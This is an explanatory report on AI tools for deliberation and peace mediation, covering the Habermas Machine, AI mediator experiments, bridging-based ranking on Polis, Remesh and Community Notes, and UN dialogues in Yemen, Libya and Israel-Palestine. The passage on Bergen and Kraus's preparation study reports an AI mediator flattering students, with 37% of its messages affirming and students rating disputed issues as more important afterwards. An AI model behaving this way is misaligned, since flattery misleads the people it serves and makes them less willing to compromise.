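Convergence is only part of what deliberation does to opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) examines three large deliberative polls and finds much of what it calls opinion mixing, in which participants change their order relative to each other instead of all shifting the same way. The result may be consensus or polarisation, depending on the issue, the arguments and where people started. Much of this would not show up in DeepMind's agreement score, which stays the same if two members of a group persuade each other and swap sides.

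A group can also converge by moving further towards the view it started with. *Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, reports a small Dutch experiment that compared two AI facilitators in discussions of climate policy. One summarised the conversation and looked for common ground. The other drew on a national survey to introduce arguments from kinds of people missing from the group. More participants moved towards their group's initial leaning with the consensus-seeking facilitator. Only 16 students took part, so the result is little more than a reason to check for the effect in larger trials.

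#### The virtual citizens' assembly

DeepMind's team also tried the Habermas Machine with 200 people who, as a group, matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits citizens' assemblies by lot, found the participants. They met online in small groups for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023. Every group discussed the same nine subjects: immigration, the retirement age, the prison population, Brexit, climate change, universal childcare, the minimum wage, national pride and the value of the internet.

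Agreement within groups rose, as it had in the earlier trials. Because every group had the same nine questions, the researchers could also check whether opinions had shifted across the whole assembly, and they found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
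| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. These were exploratory analyses of nine questions, so one or two marginal results could be due to chance. The assembly had no comparison group discussing the same questions without the machine, so the table cannot separate the machine's effect from the effect of thinking about a subject for 15 minutes. The team found no evidence that slanted statements caused the shifts.

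Opinions on Brexit did not change. The team had expected views on it to be more entrenched, and this is probably the most relevant of the nine results for diplomacy. Most of the questions in these trials were deliberately easier. A language model generated 10,000 questions, and the researchers kept about 5,500 after a review meant partly to lower the risk of offensive comments. Real mediators often work with the people such a review tries to avoid provoking.

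The main trials also measured opinions only immediately before and after the session, so they cannot show whether participants who moved towards the group still held their new view a week later, after talking to friends who had not been there.

### Do people reach a decision that holds?

Nothing depended on the outcome of the Habermas Machine's discussions. The experiments that most resemble negotiating a real settlement are role-plays in which participants can win or lose something.

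Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, staged a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer says the wrong jersey arrived and wants a refund, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. An AI system played the buyer in every dispute, and the 164 people who played the seller learned this only afterwards. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had a human one recruited online, and some had none. Both kinds of mediator knew what each side cared about most and could step in after any message.

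One side walked away in 47% of disputes with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. The sample was so small that these differences could easily be due to chance. An experiment would need more than 300 disputes in each condition to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of 11 points between AI and human mediators. So this experiment doesn't show whether the AI mediator helped people settle.

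The AI mediator did seem to calm people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, average negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 just before the mediator spoke to 0.18 just after, while human mediators produced no significant drop. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human judgements moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear or sadness, which also counted towards the total. When Hale and Gratch analysed anger alone, the difference between the conditions fell just short of statistical significance.

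The researchers also tested whether mediators helped people find better deals. If the buyer cares most about the refund and the seller about the bad review, both can gain by giving way on the point that matters less to them. The AI mediator suggested such trades at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Where the two sides' priorities differed most, their combined score tended to be higher with the AI mediator, but only with marginal significance (p = 0.056). A walkout counted as zero for both sides, so the combined score reflects both how many disputes settled and how good the settlements were.

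The AI buyer is a serious limitation. When people played both parts in earlier versions of this dispute, about one in five disputes ended without a deal, compared with about half in this study. An AI mediator's success in calming a person arguing with an inflexible AI may not carry over to a dispute between two angry people.

There is better evidence that AI facilitation can help a group choose correctly when a correct answer exists. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to select a candidate. With a language model facilitating, 56.5% of groups chose the right one, compared with 32.6% of groups without a facilitator. Each condition had 46 groups, and two styles of facilitation did equally well. A gain this large could matter to a delegation weighing technical options. But a border dispute has no correct answer, and the experiment didn't test whether a group would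 stand by a choice that later began to hurt its interests.

#### Preparing people to negotiate

Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus tested AI at an earlier stage, before the parties meet. In the first experiment of *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI system for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional mediator. In both groups, trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale, and confidence in a good outcome rose slightly more. Only the human mediators significantly raised students' confidence in their own negotiating, and neither the AI nor the professionals made students feel better prepared to understand the other side. The system inferred the students' preferences more accurately than the professionals did, with a typical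 error about a third smaller.

The AI also flattered the students. About 37% of its messages contained affirming remarks, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages, and some students complained that it was too positive. After talking to it, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who had spoken to a professional rated them 0.36 points less important. The samples are small, but the pattern is worrying because preparation should make people more willing to trade.

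Bergen and Kraus then instructed the system to challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if the flatmates saw things differently. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 17%. The rise in trust was smaller and no longer statistically significant. People may like a mediator less when it does more of a mediator's job, in which case ratings of trust and satisfaction would mislead designers. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the two versions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

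All the measures of preparation were the students' own reports just after the conversation. No negotiation followed either experiment, so no one knows whether the better-prepared students would have struck better deals.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work, and warn that a policy people support in principle may still fail in practice if those people do not trust each other. An experiment could address this by giving the groups a real decision that requires both sides to give something up, and checking months later who has kept to it.

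### Other countries, languages and professional mediators

DeepMind's team sees no reason why its results would hold only in Britain, but its own trials cannot show whether they hold elsewhere. Later experiments in other countries mostly tested other tools, so they are not strict replications.

In *From Divergence to Consensus*, Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025) tested a fairly similar idea at the Hellenic Open University in Greece. Participants discussed topics such as climate action and access to clean water in a live chat. A language model proposed a consensus text, asked anyone who rejected it why, and tried again with a different approach, such as clarifying a misunderstanding or offering a compromise. Of the three models compared, ChatGPT 4.0 needed the fewest attempts. The study did not compare the models with a human mediator. Its main measure was how closely the wording of the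 final text matched participants' opening positions, so a text could score well even if no one had changed their opinion.

Before language models became common, researchers tried simpler AI facilitators in conflict-affected places. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles describe studies of D-agree, a discussion platform that sorts messages into issues, ideas, and arguments for and against. Researchers used it in five Afghan cities and in Japan, and reported that it helped groups move towards consensus. These studies show that people outside Europe and North America will work with such software.

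*Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* covers the widest range of languages. It reports on Deliberative Polls in six middle-income countries, with briefing materials in English, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish. The automated moderator on Stanford's online platform managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk and intervened when people were uncivil, but it did not draft group statements. The project had control groups, but participants received about ten hours of briefings, small-group discussion and sessions with experts. Any difference from the control groups would therefore reflect the whole programme, of which the moderator was a small part.

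Only Bergen and Kraus's preparation study included professional mediators, who spent ten minutes with one student at a time. None of these experiments compared an AI system with an experienced mediator who had two real parties and enough time to work.

*AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025) tested conversations between individuals and an AI system. Talking to the system increased empathy across cultures among participants from the United States but not among Latin Americans, who used their own languages. If an AI mediator has the same weakness, the average result across both sides of a negotiation could look good even though one side gets nearly all the benefit.

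## How platforms find agreement across divided groups

An average across two sides can be high even when one side gets almost nothing, and a simple vote count has the same weakness. A second type of tool, which includes Polis and Remesh, tries to avoid this problem. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and software then looks for statements that opposing groups both approve. Because participants write the statements, the platform doesn't have to draft any.

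The general method is bridging-based ranking, which ranks statements by the approval they get from groups that normally disagree, instead of by total approval. The UN's digital dialogues use it through Remesh. Community Notes, the feature on X (formerly Twitter) that lets volunteers attach corrections to misleading posts, also uses it. Meta has modelled its own notes programme on X's, according to *Community Notes* (2025).

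### Ranking by each side's approval

Suppose 60 people on one side of a dispute and 20 on the other vote on two statements.

| | Side A (60 people) | Side B (20 people) | Total approval | Lowest approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 95% | 40% | 81% | 40% |
| Statement Y | 75% | 80% | 76% | 75% |

Total approval picks X, by 65 votes to 61, although most of side B doesn't want it. Remesh uses a rule called max-min agreement, which picks Y. The score of a statement is

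a_min(s) = min a(s, G), taken over all the groups G.

Here s is the statement, G is one of the groups, a(s, G) is the share of that group that agrees with s, and "min" means the smallest of those shares. The statement with the highest score wins. Even if Side A had 6,000 members, Y would still beat X by 75% to 40% at the same approval rates.

Polis instead multiplies the groups' approval rates. X scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 and Y scores 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so Y wins again. But *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two rules can disagree. For example, 60 people might approve a statement across a group of 70 and a group of 30. If 42 of them are in the larger group and 18 in the smaller, approval is 60% in each and the product is 0.36. If 30 are in each group, approval is 43% and 100%, and the product is 0.43. Polis ranks the second pattern higher, while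 max-min ranks the first higher because its lowest approval rate is 60% rather than 43%. For a text that both sides must accept, max-min is easier to defend, because high approval on one side cannot make up for low approval on the other.

However, max-min is unreliable when subgroups are small. If a statement has 80% approval throughout the population and a platform checks it in twelve separate subgroups of ten people, each subgroup has a 12% chance of showing approval of 60% or less, purely by the luck of who is in it. There is a 79% chance that at least one of the twelve will come out that low, and max-min scores the statement by its lowest subgroup. An organiser who adds subgroups for age, religion and region to be inclusive can therefore end up rejecting good statements more or less at random.

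### Collecting statements and votes

A Polis conversation opens with seed statements written by the organiser. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass, and they can add their own. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers typically wrote 23 seed statements. Organisers also decide which of the participants' statements to keep. In conversations where new statements kept arriving, the typical organiser rejected 30% of them.

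Nobody can vote on everything in a large conversation. The median first visit lasted about four minutes, and in the open-ended conversations the typical participant voted on 15% of the statements. The platform therefore has to choose which statements each person sees. According to *Comment Routing*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, the software draws statements at random but gives better odds to those that are new, help to show where a person stands, or seem likely to build consensus.

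The last preference is stronger than it sounds. Gelauff worked out from the source code that, after ten votes, a statement everyone had agreed with got 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that everyone had disagreed with. If the first ten voters happen to come from one side, a proposal that the other side would have welcomed may hardly be shown again. (From March 2025 to July 2026 a software bug gave all statements equal odds, so conversations from that period sampled votes differently.)

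Polis also automatically counts every author as agreeing with their own statement. Among the statements that Gelauff could check, 18.5% had an author whose other votes suggested disagreement. Some people may post a view to see how others react.

Remesh works more like a live meeting. Participants join through a link, give details such as age or nationality, and answer an open question in their own words. They then vote on other people's answers, either by agreeing or disagreeing with one or by choosing between two. Each round takes a few minutes, and the moderator sees the results as they come in and can add a question. A session usually has around ten such questions, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders.

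### Filling in the missing votes

The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and most of its cells are empty. Matrix completion means estimating the empty cells from the filled ones. If people who have voted like you mostly agree with a statement you never saw, the software predicts that you would agree too. Streaming services use a similar method to guess which films a customer will like.

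Polis uses a cruder method, described by Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues in *Polis* (2021), which fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. This can hide a division. Suppose ten of the 20 people on side B never saw statement X, and four of the other ten approved it. Overall approval among the votes cast is then 61 out of 70, or 87%. Filling the ten gaps with that average would raise side B's apparent approval from 40% to about 64%, because the average mostly reflects side A's votes.

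Polis limits the distortion from filled-in votes by using them only to sort people into groups. It calculates the approval rates in its ranking from votes people actually cast. But the filled-in votes still blur the groups, because they make someone who votes on few statements look like an average participant. To compensate, Polis drops people with fewer than seven votes and moves the rest further from the average position, a correction that Small and colleagues themselves call "somewhat ad hoc".

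On Remesh, the inferred votes count towards the approval rates, so a wrong guess can change which statement wins. The guesses are probably least accurate for small groups with unusual views, because the software has few similar voters to learn from. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that max-min could reject a valuable statement because the software had predicted, perhaps wrongly, that one subgroup would dislike it.

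Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, raises a more basic objection: filling in votes attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. That may be tolerable for drawing up a shortlist, but it would be much less so for telling a delegation that its own public had endorsed a clause, when most of the "votes" were estimates. Unless participants then vote on the shortlisted statements themselves, a platform is reporting predicted agreement. Konya and colleagues dealt with this by holding a final vote in which every participant voted on every shortlisted statement, so none of the votes were estimates.

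### Deciding who the groups are

All of these scores depend on how the platform divides people into groups. Remesh organisers usually name the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. This is easy to explain and guarantees each named group a say, but someone has to decide which groups to name. Konya and colleagues made Palestinian citizens of Israel a third group because a two-way division might have marginalised them. With only two groups, a statement could still have scored well even if most Palestinian citizens of Israel rejected it.

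Polis groups people by how they vote. It first turns the table of votes into a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together on the map. A clustering program then tries dividing them into two to five groups, each gathered around a centre point, and keeps the number of groups that separates people most cleanly.

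In 2015 the Taiwanese project vTaiwan used Polis to consult the public on whether and how to regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and the platform analysed the 1,238 who had cast enough votes. They split into a group that favoured Uber and a group that opposed it. Polis mapped their votes in two dimensions, which accounted for 22% and 6% of the variation, so the map left out more than 70% of it. The map still captured the division that mattered most for that policy, but in a conflict with several overlapping divisions it could easily miss one.

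The groups are also less definite than they look on screen. Polis cannot report just one group, even if everyone broadly agrees, and three-quarters of the conversations with a recorded number of groups ended with two. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations and got a different number in 42 of them, usually a higher one. The numbers differ because Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the outcome. Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated groups are better, but could not reproduce the reported ones from the published data.

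Grossi is wary of using language models for high-stakes decisions because nobody can repeat their computations. Polis has a milder form of this problem. Its mathematics is standard and published, but an outsider can repeat its result only if the organiser has recorded every intermediate step.

Blair and colleagues propose dropping the single division. They treat every statement as dividing the people who approve it from those who don't, and score each statement by how well it bridges all these divisions on average. In one version, a statement scores well if many people approve it and those people disagree with each other about a lot of other things. In their tests, this ranking was much less sensitive to missing votes than the one Polis uses. The approach can be a problem in diplomacy, however. A ceasefire needs the consent of two particular parties, and a statement could bridge dozens of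 minor divisions but fail to bridge the one between them.

### The Community Notes method

Community Notes does not sort people into groups at all. It places each person and each statement somewhere on a line between opposing viewpoints, and predicts every vote with the formula

v̂(s, p) = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s.

- v̂(s, p) is the predicted vote of person p on statement s, where 1 means approval and 0 means rejection.
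- μ is the overall level, or how readily people approve of statements in general.
- i_p is the voter's tendency: high for someone who approves of almost everything.
- i_s is the statement's quality, meaning the approval it gets beyond what the other terms explain.
- f_p and f_s are the positions of the voter and the statement. If both have the same sign, their product is positive and raises the predicted vote. If they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

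The program adjusts all these numbers to make its predictions fit the known votes as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the original version, in which the penalty on the first three terms was five times as heavy as the one on positions. The program therefore attributes votes as far as it can to people favouring their own side, and only the remainder to the statement. A note appeared publicly if its quality reached 0.40.

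For statements X and Y, suppose the overall level is 0.5, every voter's tendency is zero, side A is at position +1 and side B is at −1. The formula then reproduces X's approval rates of 95% and 40% with a quality of 0.175 and a position of 0.275. It reproduces Y's rates with a quality of 0.275 and a position of −0.025. Y ranks higher because its quality is higher, while most of side A's support for X above the overall level comes from X's position.

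That result depends on where zero lies on the line. If the program had put side A at +0.5 and side B at −1.5, so that the average of all 80 voters was zero, the same approval rates would give X a quality of 0.3125 and Y 0.2625. X would then win, as it does on total approval. The formula does not require two sides of unequal size to be equally far from zero. Where one side has many more participants, an organiser should check the ranking against max-min, which cannot fail in this way when the groups are correct.

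The method did well in its original setting. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, showed survey respondents misleading tweets with or without a note. Notes chosen simply because 84% of their ratings were positive made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, and notes chosen by the new formula made them 41% less likely. The team used that same survey to choose its formula, which may have inflated the result. In a later survey, the formula's notes made people 26% less likely to agree. In the earlier survey, Republicans rated the formula's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by other methods, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

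Some of the design would not suit a peace process. Twitter's program ignored raters whose early ratings too often differed from the eventual verdict. This filter and a check on raters' own notes together removed about half of all raters. The precaution is reasonable for judging whether a correction is helpful, but in a political dialogue it would exclude the people who dissent most often. The formula also represented disagreement along a single dimension, and a conflict with three parties may need more than one.

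Konya and colleagues used both methods. They shortlisted statements that passed a max-min threshold and added those that the Community Notes formula rated as high in quality and close to neutral in position. The formula let in statements that max-min would have rejected because of low agreement in one small subgroup.

### Making sense of free text

Voting platforms need short statements, but people often explain their views at length in interviews or survey answers. Sensemaking tools use a language model to organise these longer responses. One such tool is Talk to the City, open-source software from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute. The model extracts the separate claims from each answer, sorts them into topics and subtopics, and merges those that make the same point. Readers of the resulting report can open any claim to see the quotations behind it.

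If one villager says the checkpoint makes her late for work and another says his crops rot there, the report might list "the checkpoint harms livelihoods" with both quotations underneath, so that a mediator gets the reasons along with the positions.

The quotations let a reader who doubts a claim check whether anyone said it. It is much harder to notice a remark that the model left out, because nothing in the report points to it. To find such omissions, someone would have to check the report against a sample of the original answers. The number of quotations also doesn't measure support. Twelve people may have complained about the checkpoint while two hundred others, who were never asked about it, thought it kept them safe. A careful organiser could use such a tool to find the claims and then put them to a vote on a platform like Polis.

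### When vague statements win

Bridging platforms share the AI mediator's weakness for bland text. Konya and colleagues warn that ranking by agreement may naturally favour "anodyne" statements over ones specific enough for a peace agreement. On Polis, agreement is also very common to begin with. Gelauff found that 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, so high approval alone says little about whether a statement resolves anything. (A bland text can also conceal dissent, which is a separate problem.)

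None of the formulas above measures how specific a statement is. Konya and colleagues suggest developing an automatic measure of concreteness and combining it with the bridging score. Organisers could also ask at the start for statements that specify who should do what. More specific statements would probably get somewhat less approval, as the Habermolt comparison suggested.

But bridging can also identify specific proposals, not just platitudes. In the Uber consultation, the two groups disagreed about whether taxi drivers had bad manners and whether Uber was already regulated enough, but both supported requiring drivers to carry liability insurance, a rule that a government can write into law. A participant had to propose this rule first, because a ranking can only choose among proposals that people have made.

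## Uses in Yemen, Libya and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict

Mediators and peacebuilders have used these platforms in wars since 2020. Participants may put themselves at risk by answering, and their answers matter only if someone passes them to those who can stop the fighting. Most accounts of these projects come from the organisations that ran them, which describe the participants and the software in detail but rarely identify a negotiator who did anything differently afterwards.

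### Yemen, June 2020

On 8 and 9 June 2020, more than 500 Yemenis joined an online consultation held by Martin Griffiths, then the UN envoy for Yemen. His office ran it on Remesh with the Innovation Cell of the UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs (DPPA). No active UN mediation had used this technology before. The two teams had planned it as an online event before the Covid-19 pandemic, so it could still go ahead.

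For three hours, participants anonymously answered questions about a nationwide ceasefire, the future of the peace process and humanitarian needs. According to *Cutting-Edge Tech in the Service of Inclusive Peace in Yemen*, an article by the envoy's office (OSESGY), an overwhelming majority were very worried about Covid-19 and blamed the war for the country's poor response to it. Participants also wanted peace talks to resume.

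The office interviewed two participants afterwards. Ahmed Baider, a journalist in Sana'a, said anonymity had let people talk freely, but his slow connection meant he had to keep refreshing the page. Muna Luqman, who founded the organisation Food4Humanity, thought the participants were representative. Although she considers herself very fast at replying, she left most of the open-ended questions unanswered because the next question kept appearing before she had finished. Open-ended questions are the main reason to use Remesh instead of a survey, so people with slow connections may have had the least say in the most valuable part of the session.

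Luqman's larger complaint was that the peace process was designed to produce an agreement between two parties and shut everyone else out, and the consultation did not change that design. It also reached a fairly narrow public, because the organisers selected representatives of civil society and non-governmental organisations, according to *Leveraging AI in peace processes* by Wählisch and Kufus (2025), who both worked on digital dialogues at the UN. Griffiths acknowledged limits in reach and representation, and said that his office's outreach would inform its proposals. The office's article contains no example of a proposal that changed or of a response from either warring party, although it appeared too soon after the event to show much.

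### Libya, 2020 and 2021

In Libya, the UN held a series of dialogues alongside ongoing negotiations. Stephanie Williams, then acting head of the UN mission (UNSMIL), was the lead mediator and also asked the participants the questions. The first session, on 16 October 2020, brought together about 1,000 Libyans aged 18 to 30 for two hours, according to UNSMIL. The mission wanted their views before the first meeting of a "youth track", which about 40 young people attended by video two days later.

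Libya Herald's *Libyan youth agree on recommendations as part of Libyan Political Dialogue* (2020) reports that Williams told that meeting its recommendations would reach the agenda of the Libyan Political Dialogue Forum, a group of 75 Libyans negotiating a political settlement. A thousand young people had been able to advise the negotiators, but none could vote with them because the forum had no young members, according to *Meaningful Engagement of Young Men and Women in Building Sustainable peace* (2020) by GPPAC, a peacebuilding network. GPPAC asked for participation that went "beyond advisory or parallel process".

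In January 2021 Williams held another session with 1,000 people, most of them inside Libya. UNSMIL's *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans* (2021) reports that 76% favoured national elections on 24 December 2021 and 69% wanted a unified interim government until then. Every participant supported the ceasefire signed the previous October. Williams promised to use the answers in all the UN-led talks. Twelve days later she quoted the 76% figure in her briefing to the Security Council, which UNSMIL published.

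The negotiators had chosen that plan before these results came in, so the results cannot explain their choice. The forum agreed a roadmap in Tunisia in November 2020, according to UNSMIL's *ASRSG, Stephanie Williams, holds a Consultative Meeting*. UN News' *'Rejuvenation of Libyan patriotism' deserves full Security Council support* describes it as providing for an interim executive and elections on 24 December. The October session came before the roadmap, but its stated purpose was to inform the youth track.

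In an interview with Costa (2025), *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya*, Williams said the mission held five sessions over five months, mainly with young people, to counter false stories on social media, such as the claim that Libya could not hold elections and that only the Muslim Brotherhood wanted them. Wählisch and Kufus add that she took the findings to the negotiating parties, and that the UN published results as a reference and a possible source of pressure on the talks. Based on Williams's account, ICIP's *Peace in the digital age* credits the dialogues with pressing the political class to acknowledge popular opinion.

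So the dialogues affected how the mediator argued, in public and probably in private. But they were weaker evidence about Libyan opinion than she suggested when she told Costa that the "vast majority of Libyans" wanted elections. A thousand people is a typical sample size for an opinion poll, but pollsters try to choose a cross-section of the population. According to Wählisch and Kufus, participants in Libya were recruited through an open public call, and some sessions were aimed at youth groups. People who answer a UN invitation to discuss a UN-backed plan may like the plan more than other Libyans do.

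Even an accurate poll might have made little difference. Rosemary DiCarlo, the head of DPPA, told the UN Security Council that the elections planned for 24 December 2021 were postponed because political actors had become increasingly polarised over the electoral process, even though technical preparations were well advanced. In August 2025, the UN envoy was still asking the Council to support national elections, according to Global Issues' *Libya* (2025). She pointed to 71% turnout in recent municipal elections as a sign of how much Libyans wanted to vote. The authorities in the east had stopped the process in 16 municipalities. Libya's leaders almost certainly knew that people wanted elections, and measuring public opinion better gave them no new reason to risk losing power.

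Anonymity was valuable in this setting. Williams told Costa that the 17 women in the political talks were targeted by fake Facebook pages meant to shame and frighten them, and that one withdrew. Participants in a digital dialogue could speak without revealing their names to each other.

Ali Altiok, a peace researcher at the University of Notre Dame who interviewed participants in the Libyan and Yemeni sessions, is less convinced that they were well protected. In *Critical Evaluation of AI-Powered Digital Dialogue Tools in Peacemaking*, presented in 2023, he argues that the tools worsened the effects of unequal internet access, raised new privacy concerns and violated the principle of "do no harm", which requires peacemakers not to leave people worse off. He also thinks they reproduce colonial relations between the global North and South. These findings are preliminary and come from qualitative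 interviews, and they do not show how many participants had such problems. Luqman's and Baider's experiences support the point about internet access. The colonial charge is harder to test, though UN officials asked the questions and an American company supplied the platform.

### More than 60 dialogues in more than 20 contexts

Konya and colleagues (2025) counted more than 60 of these dialogues run by the UN, including some in Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Bolivia. CMI's *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* (2026) gives a figure of more than 20 because it counts the contexts in which DPPA has used Remesh, and one country can have many dialogues, as Libya did. (CMI is a Finnish peacemaking organisation founded by the former president Martti Ahtisaari.)

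More than 300 young people in Guatemala joined a series of dialogues about political participation, according to UN DPPA's *Using the Power of AI to Boost Youth Political Participation in Guatemala*. The UN was still teaching the method in May 2026, when its centre for preventive diplomacy in Central Asia had trainees from the region and Afghanistan try Remesh (UNRCCA, 2026).

One series of dialogues contributed to the regional strategy on youth, peace and security that Arab League leaders approved in May 2024. UN DPPA's *AI-Powered Digital Dialogues Shape Regional Arab Strategy on Youth, Peace, and Security* describes dialogues with hundreds of young Arabs as part of the preparation. Representatives of the member states also took part in the consultations, so the approval does not show that the dialogues added anything the governments would have left out. A youth strategy also requires much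 less of a government than a ceasefire does.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, 2024

The process that Konya and colleagues describe came closer to mediation than the UN dialogues did, because it produced texts for both sides to accept. It ran from April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), a network of civil society peacebuilding groups, organised it with a technical team that included Andrew Konya of Remesh. The team believed it might be the first to study language models as a way to bridge divides in an ongoing, high-stakes conflict.

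#### Three separate dialogues, then a joint one

Trust between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders had fallen so low after the attack of 7 October 2023 that the organisers first held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, with Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and with Palestinian citizens of Israel. The first group would have no encouraging results from the others to rely on, so the organisers asked Israeli Jews to go first because they were on the more powerful side. About 100 people took part in the separate dialogues, and around 120 joined the final dialogue with all three groups.

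Each dialogue began with a video call, followed by an anonymous session on Remesh. The ranking formulas then picked out the bridging answers. A language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series listed the distinct ideas in those answers and turned them into short collective statements, keeping the participants' own words where it could. Native speakers checked these drafts against the original answers, and people from all sides reviewed the statements before anyone voted on them. The drafting took a few hours, whereas several parties can spend months negotiating a politically sensitive summary.

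The team had written its instructions to the model in English. It tried several mixtures of English and translated instructions, and asked native speakers to compare the resulting statements without knowing which version had produced them. In every case, the native speakers preferred statements from the version with instructions and examples in their own language. In the joint dialogue, Google Translate immediately translated each participant's answer into Hebrew, Arabic and English. Nobody could check these translations before people voted on them, so some votes may reflect a mistranslation.

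In the separate dialogues, each group named its red lines, both what it would not accept from the other side and what it would refuse to do itself. The answers matched surprisingly well. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza listed calls for forced displacement among the top things they would not accept, and Israeli Jews had said they would refuse to talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers told each side about such matches before the joint dialogue, to show that the other side already respected some of its concerns.

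Israeli participants would not accept any justification of the 7 October attack, and some people feared that this red line would rule out discussing why it had happened. A small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and other stakeholders discussed the problem and agreed that participants could explain the causes of the attack but could not claim that it was morally right. This was perhaps the most useful mediation in the whole project, and the group did it without the software.

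#### What both sides endorsed

The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, and at least 90% of each group agreed with every one. When participants ranked the demands, an immediate ceasefire with the release of all hostages came first by a wide margin. It scored 0.88 on a scale that gives one point for each first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third, averaged with equal weight for each of the three groups. That score implies that, on average across the groups, at least three-quarters of the rankings put it first.

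A further five statements were addressed to people living in the region.

| Message to residents | Lowest support in any group | Rank by priority |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate peace | 92% | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% | 4 |
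| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

Of the five messages, the one about occupation had the least support but came second when participants ranked them by preference. The top four had similar point scores, so their exact order means little. But a process that kept only the most widely approved messages would have dropped this one first, even though it most directly concerns what the two peoples are fighting about.

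#### How much weight the results can bear

Konya and colleagues call their paper a case study, "not research". They had no comparison group, so they cannot say whether the results came from the platform, the language model or the order of the meetings. A skilled human team might have done as well with the same preparation, and the separate dialogues seem at least as important as the technology.

The participants were also unusual in that all were civil society peacebuilders who had volunteered, so they already favoured a negotiated peace and were used to working towards one. Agreement above 84% is still a real achievement, because many people at the time doubted that the two sides could hold a useful conversation. But it is weak evidence of what Israelis and Palestinians in general think. The demand to world leaders with the highest minimum support, at 94%, was to include civil society in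 peace discussions, and few people outside that group would be likely to support it so strongly.

The published results are also selective. Konya and colleagues released only results that had helped the joint dialogue take place or that they intended for outside audiences. They gave no separate figures for each side, to prevent anyone from using them to stir up division. This was a sensible precaution in a war, but it means readers can't tell how many statements failed or which group was least keen on the message about occupation.

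No official negotiator took part. ALLMEP turned the five demands into a joint letter to use in its advocacy with governments, but Konya and colleagues do not report that any government changed its position because of it. The peacebuilders went from doubting that a joint dialogue was possible to holding one. Such a change among participants is a normal aim of track 2 work, and it could matter later if some of them advise officials.

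For future projects, Konya and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for the narrow sample. A varied group of volunteers could develop the statements online, and a representative sample, reached by telephone and in person, could then vote on them. This would include people in refugee camps and rural areas, who are hard to reach online.

### Young Yemenis on WhatsApp, 2025

CMI had spent several years helping Yemen's main political parties write a shared vision of the country in 2040 as a federal democratic republic with equal citizenship and a fair division of power and wealth. The party representatives who wrote it were senior figures, in a country where 69% of people are under 30. So between January and March 2025, CMI asked 150 politically active young people what they thought of the vision. Kufus (2026), a CMI adviser, describes the project in *AI-Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen*.

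The participants came from 17 of Yemen's 21 governorates, on both sides of the front lines. They represented seven parties and political groupings, with a few independents. About 37% of the participants were women, according to CMI's *Amplifying youth voices in conflict zones* (2025), an earlier summary whose other counts differ slightly from Kufus's.

A chatbot on WhatsApp showed each person the vision and then asked ten open questions, one at a time. People could reply in Yemeni Arabic, by text or voice message, whenever they had a connection. This solved the problem of pace that Luqman had faced in 2020. About 60% of the replies were voice messages, which tended to be longer and contain more examples. Software transcribed them and translated them into English, and Talk to the City sorted the claims into topics. Answers averaged 250 words and most people answered every question, so there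 must have been around 350,000 words to read.

#### Support for the vision, and three even splits

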